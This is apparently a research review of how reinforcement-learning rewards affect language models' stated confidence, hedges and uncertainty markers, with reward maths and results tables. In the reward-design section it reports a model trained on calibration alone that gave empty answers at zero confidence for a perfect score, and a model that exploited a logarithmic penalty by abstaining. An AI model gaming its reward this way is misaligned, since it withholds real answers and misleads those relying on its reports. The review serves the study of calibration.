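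None of this shows that the model changed its mind at that "Wait". Suppose a model inserts the word at random, on average once every 20 sentences when it is unsure and once every 50 when it is sure. The number of "Wait"s in a trace would then be a good guide to the model's confidence, even though no single "Wait" would mark a moment of doubt.

The lack of consistent timing doesn't prove that expressions of doubt are placed at random. Probes and forced answers track which final answer the model favours, while a "Wait" often concerns one intermediate step. A model may express doubt about a multiplication while still favouring option B, and the output of a probe trained to detect B would not change. Doubt may also build up over several steps before the model expresses it, with a delay that varies from trace to trace.

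A more direct test would compare points within the same trace. Researchers could pair every "Wait", including those followed by no change, with a nearby sentence that has no marker. Just before each point, they would sample several forced answers, both to the question and to the calculation in progress. If these answers disagreed more before a "Wait" than before the paired sentence, the word would mark real doubt at that point, and the difficulty of the question could not explain the difference. To test whether the model also doubts the right step, they would have to plant an error at a known place in the trace.

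## Can training make expressed uncertainty accurate?

Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. If developers add a penalty for inaccurate confidence to the usual reward, calibration error falls sharply on questions like those in training, with almost no loss of accuracy in the answers. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error usually falls too, but it can stay large. A model can also learn to put a special marker in its trace when it is likely to be wrong, although it still leaves many mistakes unmarked. It is unclear whether the ordinary hedges in the trace also become more accurate.

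### What the reward pays for

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, q the model's stated confidence, and z the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An outcome reward equals z, so its expected value is p whatever q is. The reward does not push stated confidence up or down, so stated confidence can drift as training changes the rest of the model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the outcome reward:

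reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the model's expected reward is highest, at p², when it states its true chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the expected reward.

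Suppose a model could give answer A, which is right with probability 0.7, or answer B, which is right with probability 0.2. Answer A has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.43 if it states 0.95. Answer B has an expected reward of at most 0.04.

The outcome term is essential. With the squared error alone, an honest confidence report scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 for answer A and −0.16 for answer B. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, which is higher than both. When Damani and colleagues trained an accurate model further on calibration alone, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0 and got a perfect Brier score.

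The form of the penalty matters too. A logarithmic penalty also gives a model the highest expected reward for stating its true confidence in any given answer, but the penalty has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest model expects a negative total reward unless its answer is more than about 65% likely to be right, so on harder questions a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model predicted the next draw from five options and could answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty chose −1 almost every time. With the squared penalty, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly less accurate, so a model doesn't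 always learn to exploit a flaw in its reward.

### Testing the combined reward

In their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with either the outcome reward or the combined reward. They call training with the combined reward RLCR. The RLCR model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information it needed. The table shows results on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six question sets that the model had not trained on.

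| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training the model on 15,000 mathematics problems produced similar results. The outcome reward gave 72.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.26, while the combined reward gave 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10.

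Much of the gain comes from learning the right overall level of confidence. The model trained with the outcome reward gave a confidence close to 100% for nearly every answer, which resulted in a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA. A model that always gave 62% would score 0.24, and the RLCR model scored 0.21. But the RLCR model also learned to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones, as shown by the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

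The abstract says that ordinary reinforcement learning "hurts calibration", but the evidence for this is weaker. On HotpotQA, the outcome reward lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, but the researchers had asked the base model and the outcome-reward model for confidence in different ways. When they gave the outcome-reward model the same prompt as the RLCR model, including the request to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on these sets was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. The outcome reward clearly failed to correct the overconfidence, but it may not have added much to it.

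The average for unfamiliar sets hides large differences between them.

| Question set | Accuracy (combined reward) | ECE, outcome reward | ECE, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The RLCR model was worst calibrated on the hardest set, SimpleQA, and on one of the easiest, CommonsenseQA. If its errors mostly ran in one direction within each set, its average stated confidence was about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy differed by 79 points. It seems to have learned a confidence level that suited its training questions and adjusted it only partly for other questions. Damani and colleagues point out that the outcome-reward model did well on CommonsenseQA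 by luck, since it claims near certainty everywhere and happened to be right 91% of the time. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the RLCR model was so underconfident there.

The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the outcome-reward model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to judge the outcome-reward model's answers, did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66). It ranked answers less well on the unfamiliar sets, with an AUROC of 0.58, and it requires running a second large model.

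The size of the improvement also depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09 with the combined reward and 0.38 with the outcome reward, while the newer Qwen3-8B had 0.23 and 0.36. Qwen2.5-7B's responses to HotpotQA were short, averaging 92 tokens with the outcome reward and 249 with the combined one, including the analysis. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

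### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER*, from Cohere's research lab, trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. Each estimate has its own target because the two measure different quantities. Suppose the model attempts a problem 32 times, as it does in training, and solves it 20 times. The target for the confidence before reasoning is 20/32, or 0.625, in every attempt. The target for the confidence after answering is 1 in the 20 right attempts and 0 in the 12 wrong ones. The reward falls with the squared distance from each target and is higher for a right answer.

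For the later estimate, the choice of target clearly matters. If the target were 0.625 in every attempt, the model would lose reward for noticing an error and lowering its confidence. For the earlier estimate, the choice matters less than the paper suggests, because

mean of (q − z)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the best report before reasoning is p, whether the target is the average of 32 attempts or the outcome of one. Averaging only makes the training signal less noisy.

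The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and compared several methods, including their own version of RLCR. Each cell gives ECE for the confidence stated after the answer, with the 7B model first.

| Questions | Outcome reward | RLCR | Two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211, 0.162 | 0.092, 0.029 | 0.028, 0.022 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.609, 0.400 | 0.149, 0.130 | 0.093, 0.025 |
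| TriviaQA | 0.317, 0.418 | 0.161, 0.144 | 0.082, 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789, 0.942 | 0.546, 0.437 | 0.296, 0.399 |

Most of the improvement over the outcome reward comes from adding any penalty for inaccurate confidence, which independently supports Damani and colleagues' result. Using two estimates reduced ECE further in every comparison, but accuracy on mathematics was lower than with the outcome reward, by 0.9 points for the 7B model and 1.6 points for the 30B model. The benefit for ranking is less consistent. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.753 with RLCR to 0.806 with two estimates in the 7B model, but fell from 0.807 to 0.797 in the 30B model. The researchers used the mathematics test questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so the results on the other three sets are better evidence.

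To test whether the targets matter, the researchers swapped them. ECE on the three unfamiliar sets was then higher for both models, and on GPQA-Diamond it rose from 0.025 to 0.143 for the 30B model. The swap changed both targets at once, but by the argument above, the increase probably came from the target for the later estimate. For the 30B model, the training schedule may also have contributed. The paper describes the swapped run as 400 steps of preliminary training and 100 of full training. That was the 7B model's original schedule, but the 30B model's was 100 and 400.

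The paper suggests that the method works on unfamiliar questions because the model first estimates whether it can solve the problem. The 30B model's estimates are evidence against this. Its average confidence before reasoning was between 0.88 and 0.94 on all four sets, including SimpleQA, where it answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. After answering, it lowered its confidence on SimpleQA to 0.53 when it was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. So this model became better calibrated after answering without learning to judge in advance which questions it could solve. The 7B model's average confidence on SimpleQA before reasoning was lower, at about 0.4, but still far too high.

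### A trained marker inside the trace

A confidence score given at the end of a response comes too late to change the answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the marker `<uncertain>` while it was still reasoning. Another program could then look up the missing fact before the model answered.

The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. There was a small further penalty for using the marker more than twice. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected rewards are

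without the marker: 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

with the marker: 3.5p

Adding the marker raises the expected reward whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%, so the marker works as a yes-or-no forecast about the whole answer. The reward depends only on whether the marker appears, not on where, although Guo and colleagues describe it as marking unreliable steps. In one of their examples, the model correctly wrote that England won the World Cup in 1966, then added the marker because England hadn't won since.

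The table shows the percentage of all responses that fell into each of the four cases on 1,100 factual questions. The figures for Llama before training are calculated from the paper's accuracy and marker rates.

| Model | Right, no marker | Right, marker | Wrong, marker | Wrong, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 27.3 | 2.4 | 27.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama after training | 27.9 | 19.2 | 38.5 | 14.4 |
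| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 28.6 | 13.1 | 42.5 | 15.8 |

Wrong answers without a marker fell from 42.7% of Llama's responses to 14.4%. About a third of the answers without a marker were still wrong, so a reader can't assume that an unmarked answer is correct. For example, when asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the trained model answered golf in a single line without a marker. The correct answer was water polo.

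The model marked more of its wrong answers mainly because it used the marker more often overall. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 39% to 73%, but the share of right answers with one also rose, from 8% to 41%. Because a marker is either present or absent, these rates give an AUROC of about 0.66 both before and after training. The AUROC was about 0.71 for the trained Qwen model, and the paper's results from another evaluation of Llama with the same reward imply about 0.70. Any improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was therefore small. More frequent markers can still be useful when missing an error is worse than checking a right answer.

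Accuracy rose from 29.7% to 47.1%, which also reduced the number of silent errors. Some of this rise may only reflect better formatting, since in a wider test on other question sets, the share of responses that ended with a clear answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. In the same test, the trained model used the marker in 94.6% of its responses to MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that require several facts. About 85% of its few right answers on that set also had a marker, so the marker there mostly reflected the difficulty of the questions.

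Guo and colleagues also report that their system would look up further information for 88.2% of wrong answers. That figure is for the marker combined with a probe, which uses the activations around the first marker to determine whether a lookup is worthwhile. The figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other counts, which imply that only 499 of the 653 wrong answers (76%) had a marker for the probe to use.

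With lookups, the trained model gave exactly the expected answer to 40.9% of 2,500 questions, compared with 28.4% for an untrained model that looked up every question. But the paper doesn't show how the trained model would do if it looked up every question, or if it looked up the same number chosen at random, so some of the advantage may come from better answers rather than from better decisions about when to look something up.

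### Do ordinary hedges become more accurate too?

None of these three papers measured both whether the trained report was accurate and whether the ordinary hedges around it became accurate. The reward doesn't guarantee that the hedges will. With RLCR, a right answer stated with 0.95 confidence receives a reward of 0.9975 however many times "maybe" appears in the trace. Hedges could still improve indirectly. A wrong answer is penalised by 0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and only 0.09 at 0.3, so training would favour a hedge that led the model to lower its stated confidence before a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment makes this plausible, since removing hedges from a trace changed the confidence the model stated.

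Training can improve a model's stated confidence without making its explanations of uncertainty much better. Damani and colleagues describe their mathematics model's analyses of uncertainty as generic, even though its calibration improved substantially. In one problem, the model had to count how many different films five friends had seen. It answered 71 instead of 63, but stated a confidence of 0.6, which gave some warning of an error. In its analysis, the model attributed its uncertainty to an ambiguous phrase in the problem. The actual mistake was that it hadn't subtracted the films that smaller groups had watched together, because it had wrongly stated in its trace that this was already done.

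More specific analyses were associated with better ranking. The researchers first fine-tuned a version of the model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with the combined reward. This version's AUROC on mathematics was 0.78, compared with 0.67 without the fine-tuning. But its accuracy on unfamiliar sets was lower, at 43.8% versus 50.9%, mostly because the model put stray numbers in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

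Damani and colleagues also tested whether the text of RLCR responses contains information about correctness. They removed the confidence number and trained classifiers to predict from the rest whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with these responses than with those of the outcome-reward model, while 7-billion-parameter classifiers did about equally well with both. But the analysis in a response can still state the model's confidence in words. One of the paper's examples ends by calling the confidence in the answer "relatively low", so a classifier could use that statement instead of any hedges in the reasoning.

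In the traces printed in *CALIBER*, hedges only sometimes match the numerical confidence stated with them. The trained model wrote "I'm really not confident" about the founding date of a Colombian town and stated a confidence of 0.3. It also wrote "Wait" and "I'm not 100% certain" about the singer Bessie Smith's voice type, then stated 0.8 and was right. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate changes in confidence, so the examples can't show how often hedges and stated confidence match.

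Guo and colleagues come closest to the missing measurement. They trained a separate model to state a confidence number, using the same reward as RLCR. Its average confidence fell from 0.87 to 0.40, and its wrong answers mostly got low values. They describe asking a language model to judge from the reasoning alone, ignoring the number, whether each wrong answer was assertive or hedged. The reported share of assertive errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. But the paper elsewhere gives exactly the same percentages for wrong answers with stated confidence above 0.5. The result therefore appears to be based on the stated numbers, so it can't serve as independent evidence about hedges.

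Training a model to state accurate probabilities could make its reasoning less informative. Singh (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, reports that ordinary training on the chain of thought corrupts the reasoning behind a forecast. With gradient masking, which excludes part of the text from the training update, the forecast still followed from the reasoning.

Researchers could measure both effects with traces they already have. They could score the hedges in each trace before and after training, using a method such as Pandey and colleagues' ratio, and compare how well the hedges and the stated number predict errors on the same questions. They would need to leave out the analysis and any trained marker, since the reward acts on those directly, and use several attempts at each question to rule out an effect of difficulty.
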